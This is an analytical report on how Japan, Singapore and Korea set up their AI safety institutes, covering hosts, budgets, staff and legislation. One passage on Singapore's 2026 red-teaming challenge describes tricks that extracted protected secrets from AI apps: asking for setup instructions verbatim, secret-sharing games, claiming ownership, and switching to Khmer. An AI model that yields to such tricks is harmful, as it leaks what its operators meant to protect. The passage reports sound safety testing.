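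Pay was an obstacle. The party proposed letting J-AISI hire experts on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants earn. IPA employs the institute's staff, so the Cabinet Office asked METI and IPA to change IPA's salary scales and rules. Having to go through a host is a drawback, but a small one, because IPA and METI can change the rules without going to parliament.

The new money was much more generous. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 contained ¥8.8 billion for strengthening the institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. The Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to use it to:

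- develop ways of evaluating AI, mainly the safety of output in Japanese, and offer them to companies
- write guidelines and make checking tools for AI agents
- pay AIST for research and standards on robots that work alongside people
- study how to test advanced models before release, and start preparing a dedicated facility for this

For pre-release testing, then, the money pays mainly for preparation. METI's plan for projects from the same budget is also fairly modest. By March 2027 J-AISI was to publish one guide, one tool, three datasets and one evaluation program, and to work out a scheme for certifying AI systems. METI's diagram shows the money going from the Cabinet Office to METI and then to IPA, which pays private companies to build the tools and data. The Cabinet Office had just criticised J-AISI for relying on other people's work, and under this plan J-AISI would do so again with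 more money. Contracts make sense for an office of 30 people that has to spend a large sum in about a year. But if the institute is to test models itself, it will need researchers on its own payroll, and a one-off budget is a poor way to pay for permanent staff. The Cabinet Office accepted this and listed stable funding as a task for later.

### Why joint supervision needs a change in the law

The party also proposed that the Cabinet Office supervise J-AISI's work jointly with the existing ministries, and that the Cabinet Office and METI each pay the institute a regular grant. In the April slides, officials noted that joint supervision would need a change in the law.

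IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, created by a statute that names the ministers who supervise and fund it. J-AISI's work is legally IPA's work. Although the Cabinet Office can lead the council that gives J-AISI its policy directions, it cannot set IPA's targets or pay IPA a regular grant in its own right unless parliament adds it to the supervisors named in the statute.

Until then, the Cabinet Office has to send the institute's money through METI. On 30 January 2026 it transferred the supplementary budget to METI, which was to pass it on to IPA for the institute. This works for a single sum, but the Cabinet Office has to arrange each transfer separately, and IPA must still account to METI for the spending.

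Kishida's government could open J-AISI within two months of announcing it because putting the office in IPA needed no new law. But IPA has its own statute, which made it difficult to change who was in charge when the government wanted to do so two years later. Not every host creates this difficulty, since the British institute changed departments in 2026 on the government's decision alone.

The list of ministers responsible for IPA can grow, as it did when the Digital Agency joined METI as a supervisor. Neither the party nor the Cabinet Office suggested moving J-AISI out of IPA, even though they criticised J-AISI's size, pay, funding and supervision. They presumably thought that changing IPA's rules would be easier than moving J-AISI.

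### What had changed by December 2026

At the end of March 2026 J-AISI had about 30 people, counting part-timers, no more than in January 2025. AISI repeated its complaints from the year before about civil-service pay and a structure with too many layers to act quickly. Three months after the Basic Plan promised to double the staff "immediately", there was no visible increase. It was too early to tell whether the plan was working, since the first secondees were not due until April and officials had only just asked the ministries for them.

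The supervision change was also slow. In April the Cabinet Office said it needed to study joint supervision and stable funding by the end of spring. The government does not appear to have made the legal change by December 2026.

The Cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, and an outline of the plan provided for a revision every year for the time being. Strengthening J-AISI was one of six themes in the Cabinet Office's discussion paper for the first revision, along with investment, institutional reform, training, human skills and data. The government released a draft on 19 June 2026. According to Jiji Press in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the draft gave prominence to AI-assisted cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The Cabinet was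 to approve the revision after a public consultation.

### Penalties, and a place in the law for J-AISI

By the autumn the government had also decided that the 2025 law was too weak. A seven-member Cabinet Office working group, made up mostly of academics and lawyers and chaired by Professor Jōji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, first met on 28 October 2026 to review it. Members said that collecting information from companies on a voluntary basis worked in some cases and not in others, and that Article 16 assumes harm has already happened, which makes it hard to demand a report when harm is only likely. The secretariat later added that some companies had refused to cooperate with government investigations under the article, 日本時事新聞 reported on 19 November.

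On 11 November the secretariat proposed four additions to the law. Providers of AI above a certain level of capability would have to take safety measures against specified risks and report to the government. The government could recommend measures to them and, if necessary, order them to act, with penalties for those that disobeyed. On 18 November the group's draft outline limited the penalties to companies that ignore a demand for a report or disregard the government's instructions, so that a company would not be punished simply for failing to take safety measures. The rules would apply to foreign services that are used to a certain extent in Japan, and would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI that behaves in unexpected ways. The group had not yet decided how capable a model would have to be for the law to cover it.

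At the 11 November meeting, J-AISI's role was one of the questions for members to discuss. At the next meeting, a week later, "expanding the role" of the institute was one of five items that the amended law was to set out, along with the duty to take safety measures, the duty to report, the power to recommend and order, and the penalties. The working group therefore wanted to include J-AISI's role in the AI law, but it left open how large that role would be.

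A role in the AI law would not necessarily make J-AISI a legal body. Parliament could give it tasks while leaving it inside IPA, and according to 日本時事新聞's list of the five items, the outline did not include joint supervision by the Cabinet Office. If companies have to take safety measures, J-AISI's most likely role is the technical one of judging whether those measures are good enough. Ministers would still issue the orders, so the institute would not become a regulator, but companies would find it harder to refuse its requests than they do now.

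It is less clear that J-AISI could do the job. In April the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute could not evaluate AI models itself, but in its November outline the secretariat described the institute as a body that carries out safety evaluations of them. J-AISI may have made progress in those seven months with a much larger budget. But the secretariat was proposing to give the institute a bigger role in law, so it had an interest in making the institute sound ready.

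Companies' views on the law also matter for what J-AISI will be able to test. The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary measures were not enough and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, but asked for a system in which one evaluation and one report would count in every country. Under such a system, J-AISI might often accept another institute's results instead of running its own tests. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release. If the government agrees, the pre-release testing that the ruling party wanted J-AISI to do would still depend on the companies' consent.

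On 27 November the government's expert panel on AI strategy presented an outline of the bill. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, but does not cover what the outline said about J-AISI. The government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. According to 日本時事新聞, a separate council under the chief cabinet secretary, whose agenda includes the review of the AI law, planned to leave the details of stronger AI governance until after the New Year.

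## Singapore: a university research centre named as the national institute

Singapore had much less to do than Japan because it named as its institute a university research centre that already had a grant and a programme of work. Japan had to assemble a council of ministries, an office and a staff first.

### A research centre and a testing toolkit

Josephine Teo, then the minister for communications and information, launched the Digital Trust Centre (DTC), hosted by Nanyang Technological University (NTU), on 1 June 2022. Its S$50 million (about US$39 million at 2026 exchange rates) came from the National Research Foundation, which funds public research, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that promotes the digital economy and regulates telecoms and media. The investment was to run for five years, according to OpenGov Asia's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million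 to Bolster Digital Trust Capabilities*.

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) works on "trust technologies". IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) gives as examples methods of analysing data without exposing private details and methods of checking and explaining how an AI system behaves. The DTC was to support research on such methods at universities and research institutes, help companies turn the results into products, give businesses a place to try out new ways of sharing data, and train 100 researchers. Testing AI was therefore only part of its job from the start. AI evaluation still falls within one of the centre's four research areas, and the other three are the analysis of sensitive data, secure computing and digital identity.

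Meanwhile IMDA was building its own tests. With the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, it developed AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit released shortly before the DTC opened. Companies use it to test their own AI systems. IMDA's *Trust Tech* describes a guided interface that takes a company through a set of technical tests, giving it results to support a claim that it uses AI responsibly. Ten companies tried the first version. In 2023 Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation, through which outside companies and programmers help develop the tools. The foundation had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026, according to the government's *NAIS update* (2026), a revision of the national AI strategy.

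On the day the DTC opened, IMDA also signed an agreement on privacy technology with a Montreal centre that supported the Global Partnership on AI, an international group in which governments work with outside experts. The government intended to contribute more to the partnership through the DTC. Two years before the DTC became an AI safety institute, IMDA was already negotiating an international AI project for Singapore and leaving the research to the DTC.

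### What the designation added

On 22 May 2024, the day after the leaders' session of the Seoul AI summit, Singapore announced that the DTC was its AI safety institute. The university's one-sentence notice, the Digital Trust Centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), states that IMDA "established" the DTC as the institute, although the centre was already nearly two years old.

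The designation came with a list of tasks. The institute would work on gaps in the science of AI safety, bring together researchers from across the country, cooperate with foreign institutes, and give the government scientific advice on AI governance. It would start with four areas:

- testing and evaluation
- the safe design, development and deployment of models
- content assurance, which presumably means checking where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it
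- governance and policy

Officials announced no separate budget for any of this. Nine days later, Teo (2024) said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* that the government was "strengthening" the DTC, but gave no sum. The S$50 million often mentioned alongside the institute is money the government had committed two years earlier for the whole centre, including its privacy research, work with companies and training of researchers, so it cannot be compared directly with the start-up money of the British and American institutes. The government also published no staff figure for the institute.

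The designation gave the DTC no legal powers over AI companies, and Teo's speech helps to explain why. She said that Singapore had no immediate plans for a general AI law, partly because existing laws covered many of the harms. For example, the government could order a correction to a false online story whether a person or an AI had written it, and it had updated the Penal Code so that threatening to distribute someone's intimate images was a crime even if the images were fake. Teo also argued that nobody yet knew enough about which safeguards worked, just as nobody understood all the risks of cars, or all the ways to reduce them, when ordinary people first bought them.

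Teo sorted Singapore's tools for governing AI into laws, research, and practical guidance for companies, and put the DTC under research. The institute was to supply evidence that might support rules later. Two years later, the government was still assessing whether it needed a general AI law.

The DTC responded to being named the national institute largely by fitting its existing research to the role. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* matches the centre's four research areas to goals for the institute, linking work on analysing sensitive data, for example, to the goal of protecting privacy. It also lists six projects (three at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore) and gives each one's relevance to the institute. Some of the matches are close, such as a project on finding bias and toxic content in image generators, which is listed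 under red teaming. Others are loose, such as a project on checking that a computation is correct when some of the parties may be cheating, which is listed under improving language models.

J-AISI did much the same when it presented its partners' 20 projects as a single programme. The DTC did set out research themes that suit an AI safety institute, including automated red teaming, watermarks for AI-generated content and ways of tracing harmful content to its creator. But without dates or budgets for these themes, it is hard to tell which ones the designation prompted.

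### Who does the work

The DTC is the named institute, but IMDA has the larger role in running it. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes IMDA as "the overall government agency" for the institute. IMDA develops basic policy and deals with foreign institutes and other government agencies. The DTC leads the country's research on trust technologies, and the two share responsibility for the institute's technical work.

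Official descriptions disagree on what the institute is. According to the institute's website, the Singapore AISI is the DTC, working in partnership with IMDA. The DTC's website says the centre "houses" the institute. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* (2026) presents the centre and the institute as two separate supports for AI safety, and describes the institute as developing policy as well as doing technical work. Developing government policy would be unusual work for a university research centre. "Singapore AI Safety Institute" seems to have become a name for the work IMDA and the DTC do together on AI safety.

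Singapore AISI's *Our Work* similarly blurs who built the tools, listing AI Verify and a newer toolkit, Project Moonshot, among "our testing tools" although IMDA built both. Moonshot is for generative AI and combines benchmarks with red teaming. Teo released it in the speech in which she discussed the designation, so IMDA must have developed it while the DTC was still only a research centre.

The DTC is also not a party to the agreements with other governments and with companies. IMDA and the British technology ministry made the agreement with Britain, which named the DTC as Singapore's institute, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. Singapore's digital ministry signed the agreement with the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024).

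In June 2026 IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on developing ways to test advanced models, including how safely they behave in different languages. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, noted that Microsoft had similar agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart. In Singapore, however, the company dealt with the agency behind the institute rather than the institute itself. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry in October.

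The table shows who was in charge of the main pieces of work.

| Work | Who was in charge |
|---|---|
| AI Verify (2022) | IMDA and the privacy regulator |
| Project Moonshot (2024) | IMDA, with release through the AI Verify Foundation |
| Research on trustworthy AI | DTC, with projects at universities and A*STAR |
| Red-teaming challenges (2024 and 2026) | IMDA, with outside partners |
| Tests with the Japanese, Canadian and Korean institutes | Singapore AISI, with no separate credit for IMDA or the DTC |
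| Memorandum with Microsoft (2026) | IMDA |
| Memorandum with Anthropic (2026) | Digital ministry |
| Accreditation of private testing firms (2026) | AI Verify Foundation |

The DTC may do more than this suggests, because its researchers could have designed or run much of the testing published under the institute's name without the public record showing it. But when officials name one of the two bodies as responsible for testing or guidance, they nearly always name IMDA.

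### Testing models in Asian languages

The institute's best-documented work is on how AI behaves outside English and Western cultures. IMDA's first large exercise in this area was the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge of November and December 2024, which it ran with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI models. *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (Singapore AISI, 2025), on the institute's own website, credits the event to these two organisations.

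IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the method. IMDA recruited a partner institution in each of nine Asian countries to help find experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. In online workshops before the event, each country's experts agreed on the three kinds of bias that mattered most there. Singapore's experts chose race, religion and social class. The Indian experts included caste, which the usual Western lists leave out, and the South Koreans included physical appearance.

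In November, 54 of these experts came to Singapore to test four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which the national research programme AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. Each country's team worked with three of the four, chosen partly for how well they supported its language, and did not know which model was which. The experts did one round in English and one in their own language. IMDA asked them to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model, and to flag any answer that showed a stereotype. Trained annotators then decided which flagged answers counted.

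The experts flagged 2,209 answers, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In December another 308 people from seven countries flagged 3,104 answers online, and the annotators accepted 1,887. The acceptance rate was about 60 per cent both times.

In the November event, 86.1 per cent of the accepted answers came from a single prompt. Questions about positive traits worked particularly well. When asked which Chinese city was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people, the models tended to give an answer that relied on a stereotype. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4 per cent of the accepted answers, and English prompts produced the rest. Gender bias was the most common kind, at 26.1 per cent.

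The 86.1 per cent partly reflects the contest's scoring, which encouraged single prompts because IMDA wanted to turn the results into benchmarks and single prompts are easier to reuse. IMDA acknowledged that the language gap depends to some extent on how well the participants knew each language. All these percentages are shares of the successful attempts, so they do not measure how often a model gives a biased answer to an ordinary question. To measure that, IMDA would have had to count the failed attempts as well. IMDA called the findings "indicative signals". The method, the lists of locally important biases and the data for future benchmarks are probably worth more than the headline numbers.

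The second challenge, in 2026, tested a different risk, that an AI app would reveal a secret it was supposed to protect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven simulated apps or tasks of varying difficulty, in which participants tried to extract the secret. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. Simple tricks often worked against weakly protected apps. Participants asked the app to repeat its setup instructions word for word, invented a game in which each player had to share a secret, or claimed to be the app's owner. The same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time.

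In IMDA's most striking example, a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the secret out of an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is one person and one app, and someone who has already broken into an app will have a better idea of what to ask the second time. But the full report reached the same general conclusion, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, and so had the 2024 challenge. Together, this imperfect evidence makes it fairly likely that safeguards are weaker in languages with less training data.

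AI Singapore represented the country in both challenges, and the DTC is not among the partner institutions for either. The DTC had no named part in the 2026 event even though Singapore hosted it, while J-AISI was Japan's partner institution and the Korean institute sent observers.

In the early 2026 IMDA article, Lam Kwok Yan, the DTC's executive director, argued that testers often check for cultural and language problems at the same time and get misleading results. Lam recommended first testing whether a model's answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar language, and only then trying other languages. The 2024 challenge had partly separated the two, since its English round tested for cultural bias and its regional round tested whether safeguards still worked when the language changed.

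### Testing agents, and what came of it

The institute's other main subject is AI agents. It worked with the Korean institute to test whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, using 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a page that also lists the institute's other publications, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, which a test of task completion alone would miss.

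IMDA later gave companies advice consistent with this finding. On 14 October 2026 it launched a starter kit for testing agents before companies deploy them. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the kit draws on the institute's work, a programme in which independent firms test real AI applications, and consultations with more than 20 industry participants. It sets out four steps, which are to identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. It also recommends examining what an agent does throughout a task, not only the final output. This is the clearest case of the institute's research informing national guidance, one of the tasks it was given in 2024.

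The institute has also worked with J-AISI on translating safety benchmarks and with the Canadian institute on whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. It helped lead the international network's joint tests, and studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries, who produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research. A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated version, which covers in new detail how to manage the risks of agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026).

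None of these published tests covers the dangerous abilities that the British institute was founded to study. The choice is defensible because Britain and the United States were already testing for such abilities, and few governments had much reason to test models in Malay or Khmer. It also suited Singapore's limited access to models. When Anthropic signed its memorandum in October 2026, Michael Sellitto, its head of policy for the region, said Singapore did not get priority access to the company's unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Testing for cultural bias or data leaks does not require such access, because these problems also occur in models and apps already on the market.

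### Money, staff and host since 2024

At the end of 2026, NTU still hosted the DTC, and the DTC was still the designated national institute. The institute's *About Us* page is recent, since it uses the international network's new name, but the only funding it mentions is the S$50 million that began in October 2022. If the five years run from then, the grant will end in the autumn of 2027. The institute publishes no staff numbers, so it is impossible to tell whether the designation brought in more people.

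The government plans to direct new money for AI safety research elsewhere. In its May 2026 strategy update, it committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030. Part of this will pay for new AI Research Centres of Excellence in public research institutes, and the government wants these centres to do some of its AI safety and security research. The 40-page update mentions the DTC once, for research on sharing data privately, and never refers to Singapore's AI safety institute by name. The DTC could still become involved in one of the new centres, but the government would probably have mentioned the institute if it regarded it as central to its AI plans.

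The update devotes much more space to the AI Verify Foundation. By May 2026 independent firms had tested 30 real applications in 14 sectors through the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox. In October the foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including PwC Singapore. Accreditation lasts a year and covers particular testing skills, since no firm can test every kind of system. Japan wanted its institute to grow until it could do its own testing, whereas Singapore was trying to create a market in which companies pay private firms to do much of the testing. If that works, a national institute can stay small.

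### A new label, or good use of existing expertise?

A sceptic could reasonably call the designation a change of label. The DTC kept its host and its grant, gained no legal powers, and grouped its existing projects under new headings. IMDA had already built one testing toolkit and was about to release another. It could have run both red-teaming challenges without naming an institute, much as it had developed AI Verify without one.

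On a kinder reading, Singapore avoided setting up a new body to do work it was already doing. The DTC's founding remit included ways to evaluate AI, and IMDA had spent two years turning such methods into software for companies. A new agency would have had to recruit from the same small group of specialists. The record since 2024 supports this reading fairly well. Two challenges, joint tests with three foreign institutes and a guide for companies are a respectable output for an institute with no visible budget of its own, and the work on Asian languages filled a gap.

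Singapore gave the title to the DTC although most of the relevant expertise was in IMDA, which weakens the kinder reading. The DTC was a sensible choice for long-term research, but IMDA was the more obvious candidate if the aim was to choose the body with the most experience of testing AI systems. The United States had made a choice comparable to choosing IMDA when it put its institute in NIST, its measurement agency.

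Officials have not explained why they preferred the DTC. The government may have followed the precedent of 2022, when IMDA signed the agreement with the Montreal centre and the DTC took on the research. It may also have expected foreign institutes and AI companies to find it easier to share research with a university than with IMDA, which is a regulator. There is no direct evidence for this second explanation, and companies do not seem to have minded dealing with a regulator, since Microsoft signed its testing agreement with IMDA.

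## Korea: a new institute inside a public electronics research laboratory

Unlike Singapore, Korea created a new organisation. Its institute has its own director, sections and offices, but it is a unit of ETRI, the government-funded electronics laboratory, and hires through it. It is the only one of the three institutes named in a national law.

### From the Seoul summit to the opening

Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second international AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared that Korea would set up an AI safety institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The next day, at a press briefing after the ministers' session, science minister Lee Jong-ho said the institute would open at ETRI, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024).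 Lee spoke of public anxiety about AI and promised closer cooperation with other institutes, watermarks for AI-generated content and work on international standards. In his reported remarks, he gave no reason for choosing ETRI.

Yoon's pledge and Lee's announcement came a day apart, so the government had almost certainly picked ETRI before the summit. It seems to have worked out the details of the institute's job afterwards. In a report written after the summit to help define the institute's role, 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy and Research Institute, a state policy institute, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. Officials also visited all three countries, and advisory and preparatory committees then settled the institute's aims and functions. This left ETRI more room to shape the institute than IPA had in Japan, where from the start the government wanted a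 coordinating office that wrote guidance. Still, by June the Korean government already planned an institute that would develop technology against AI errors, misuse and the risks of more autonomous systems, so it may have wanted a research body all along and chosen a laboratory for that reason.

On 18 October the government presented its plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, which has 25 ministers and outside members, including the prime minister. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that officials "shared" the plan with the committee, which formally approved a separate plan on cloud computing that day. The institute would be a new organisation within ETRI, with offices on the fourth floor of a research building in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul. Its stated vision was to be a "global AI safety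 hub representing the Asia-Pacific region". This was ambitious for an office that would open later than the Japanese and Singaporean institutes, with ten people from ETRI.

The director was Kim Myuhng-joo, an information security professor at Seoul Women's University. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that Kim was appointed on 12 November and belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, the international group with which Singapore's IMDA had also worked. A week later Kim was in San Francisco for the first meeting of the international network. The institute formally opened on 27 November with a ceremony in Pangyo.

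### What ETRI is and how it pays its staff

ETRI is a laboratory that develops technology for Korean industry. Its fiftieth-anniversary review (ETRI, 2026) lists among its main achievements a telephone exchange, memory chips, several generations of mobile phone technology, display panels and speech recognition. The review puts the economic value of everything ETRI has developed at 494 trillion won in today's money, though a laboratory's estimate of its own worth warrants some caution. The headquarters are in Daejeon, well south of Seoul.

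ETRI is one of Korea's public laboratories known as government-funded research institutes. For years, under a scheme called the project-based system, researchers at these institutes had to win outside projects to cover their research costs and salaries, as 김 (2026) explains in *전략연구사업 비중 40%...임무형 R&D에 역량 집중*. The government has since abolished the scheme. It now offers the laboratories stable funding for salaries and expects them to plan "strategic research projects" that serve national goals. According to the article's headline, such projects have a 40 per cent share at ETRI.

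The old scheme did not suit an AI safety institute. Much of an institute's work (advising a ministry, answering foreign counterparts, keeping test methods up to date) has no obvious customer to put it out to tender. The Korean institute opened while the scheme was still in use, and presumably depended on money the ministry set aside for it. The institute should fit more easily into ETRI now. *박세웅 ETRI 원장 “AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환”* (송, 2026) reports that Park Se-woong, who became ETRI's president around the end of May 2026, wants the laboratory to stop relying on government-commissioned research and concentrate on national missions.

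ETRI has also rewritten its list of official roles. The first of the six is to develop basic AI technology that everyone can trust and use (김, 2026, *AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립...전략연구사업 수행 근간 마련*). This gives the institute a more natural place in the laboratory than it had in 2024, but it also means that the host is developing the kind of technology the institute exists to test. There is no sign that this has caused trouble, but an evaluator inside a developer needs some protection from its colleagues, and public descriptions of the Korean arrangement mention none.

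### What being inside ETRI means in practice

Korea AISI's careers page, *AISI Career*, sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment website. The institute is looking for people who can test or red-team language models, and for specialists in the safety of software, nuclear systems and health care. At least some of the first staff came from elsewhere in the public sector. A later paper, *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, lists 노재원 and 조지연 as staff of the safety institute, with ETRI email addresses. Both had helped compare the foreign institutes for the Software Policy and Research Institute.

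As host, ETRI had most to offer on pay. On 26 June 2024 the government announced that public laboratories could spend the royalties they earned from their technology on salaries, which in effect removed the pay cap for their researchers. ETRI stood to gain more than any other laboratory because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. The next day its president, Bang Seung-chan, told reporters that it was now possible to attract the best scholars as director. He named as one candidate Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company. The pay gap with Naver was wide, as its chief executive had earned 600 million won the year before, excluding bonuses, twice the salary of one of the best-paid heads of a public laboratory.

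The job went to a professor, not an executive. There is no public account of whether Ha turned it down or what Kim earns, so the reform's effect on the institute is unknown. Royalties are also an odd source of pay at the institute, since they come from ETRI's other laboratories, which could reasonably want to keep them.

The director's authority is less clear. The *Organization* page on ETRI's website lists the institute after six research laboratories and before the regional and administrative divisions, so formally the director heads one of ETRI's many units. Bang spoke in June as the person doing the recruiting. But the science ministry announced Kim's appointment and described the post as leading Korea's international cooperation on AI safety, which is more than an ETRI department head would normally do. The director probably depends on ETRI for contracts, payroll and premises, and on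 the ministry for the institute's tasks and any large sum of money. In 2026, for example, the institute asked the government for a new testing facility.

Korea largely avoided the split supervision that troubled J-AISI, because the science ministry both launched the institute and makes policy for laboratories such as ETRI.

Distance from ETRI's management may also give the director some freedom. The institute's offices are in Pangyo, near the ministries' usual industry partners, while ETRI's management is in Daejeon. The institute's website has its own address and presents it as the Korea AI Safety Institute, which represents the country abroad.

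### Staff numbers and the first criticism

Under the October plan, ten people from ETRI and some secondees from other bodies would run the institute when it opened, and about 20 more would join after 2025. By the opening ceremony ETRI had lent eight people. The institute expected to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper's reports on the plan and the ceremony gave no budget. Kim said only that the government had set aside money for measures against deepfakes in 2025, so the institute would carry out evaluations in that area.

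The same article contains the earliest criticism of ETRI as the host. It argues that being an affiliate was already limiting the institute, which had too few people for international cooperation and proper safety work. The British institute, by comparison, had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year.

The institute was short of staff, but it is doubtful that belonging to ETRI was the cause. The article does not explain how ETRI kept the numbers down, and the government had always meant the institute to be small, planning for ten people from ETRI at first and about 30 in the end. The Japanese and American institutes had other kinds of host and were about as small. The criticism of ETRI is stronger on pay, which had long been capped at public laboratories, but the government had lifted that cap five months before the article appeared.

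ETRI helped the institute open by lending it the eight people who were there on the first day. Without a host, the director would have had to recruit everyone from outside. But ETRI could not provide a team already experienced in testing advanced models, which few organisations in Korea had in 2024.

### Three sections and 24 partners

The institute has a small research support section and three working sections, which Korea AISI's *Organization* describes as follows.

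| Section | Listed tasks |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration | Policy research, work with foreign institutes, response to AI risks in national security, tracking of global trends |
| AI Safety Framework | Identifying and classifying risks, developing a safety framework, evaluating AI, building the infrastructure for evaluations |
| AI Safety Research | Planning and carrying out basic research, analysing trends in the field |

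Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also lists advisory duties for the policy section, including running a consulting service, assessing AI's effects and working with the safety subcommittee of the National AI Committee, the presidential body on AI strategy.

The research section is the clearest difference from J-AISI, which said in 2024 that it was not a research organisation. According to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research*, the section's job is to develop safety technology and study future risks. This is laboratory work, and it would have been out of place in IPA.

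Korea's institute also took on the most serious risks earlier than Japan's or Singapore's, at least on paper. At the opening, Kim divided AI risks into three kinds: technical faults such as errors and bias; human misuse; and loss of control, in which he included systems that copy themselves, AI weapons and superintelligence. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives examples of risks that need national management, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. J-AISI had put off dealing with loss of control that summer, and Singapore's published tests cover neither kind of risk. Listing such risks is much easier than testing for them, particularly with a staff of 8 or 18.

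On the day of the ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum to form an AI safety consortium around the institute. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecoms company KT, Seoul National University, Korea University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* reports that they agreed to develop and try out safety frameworks together, cooperate on technology, and do policy research, including on how Korea should respond to international rules.

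A memorandum of this kind commits its signatories to little. Like J-AISI's partnership agreement, it let a small office draw on the knowledge of larger bodies, but Korea's partners included the companies whose models the institute would want to test.

### An institute that wanted to help companies

At the opening, Kim reassured those companies that the institute would be a cooperative body, not a regulator, and would help Korean AI firms reduce the risks that hindered their competitiveness. He also told reporters that he had talked to European officials in San Francisco about possible regulatory exemptions for Korean firms entering the European market. The exemptions would presumably spare firms that had complied with Korean rules from proving the same things again in Europe.

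Korea AISI is unusually open about its aim of helping business. Its statement of purpose lists helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad alongside strengthening international standards for AI safety. Other governments also hoped their institutes would help business, and Japan's industry ministry later made much the same case for enlarging J-AISI.

These goals are compatible as long as foreign customers and regulators trust Korean evaluations. Passing a test helps a company only if the tester is willing to fail companies, so a reputation for leniency would make the institute useless to them as well. In the short run the goals conflict somewhat, because an institute without legal powers needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models.

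Kim was still working towards the same goal two years later. In November 2026 he said that a Korean evaluation should not be another burden on companies and that he wanted other countries to recognise its results, so the institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of the other main countries.

### Article 12 of the AI Basic Act

Korea's general AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, passed the National Assembly on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. It combined 19 bills, according to *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an OECD summary. The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

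Article 12 of the AI Basic Act covers the safety institute. It is the last article in a chapter on the system for developing AI soundly and building trust in it, after articles on the presidential council for AI strategy and a centre for AI policy (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" the bodies it describes. The law gives the safety institute the tasks of researching and analysing risks to AI safety and cooperating on them. In its release on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented the institute and the presidential council as parts of one system for promoting AI.

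Officials described the institute's job in somewhat stronger terms when the law took effect. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the law creates a legal foundation for an institute that will "oversee" assessments of safety and trust. Kim has been clear that the institute neither licenses products nor stops them, though "oversee" could suggest a supervisor with authority over companies. The law also covers companies' duty to ensure safety (Article 32), investigations (Article 40) and fines (Article 43) well apart from the article on the institute.

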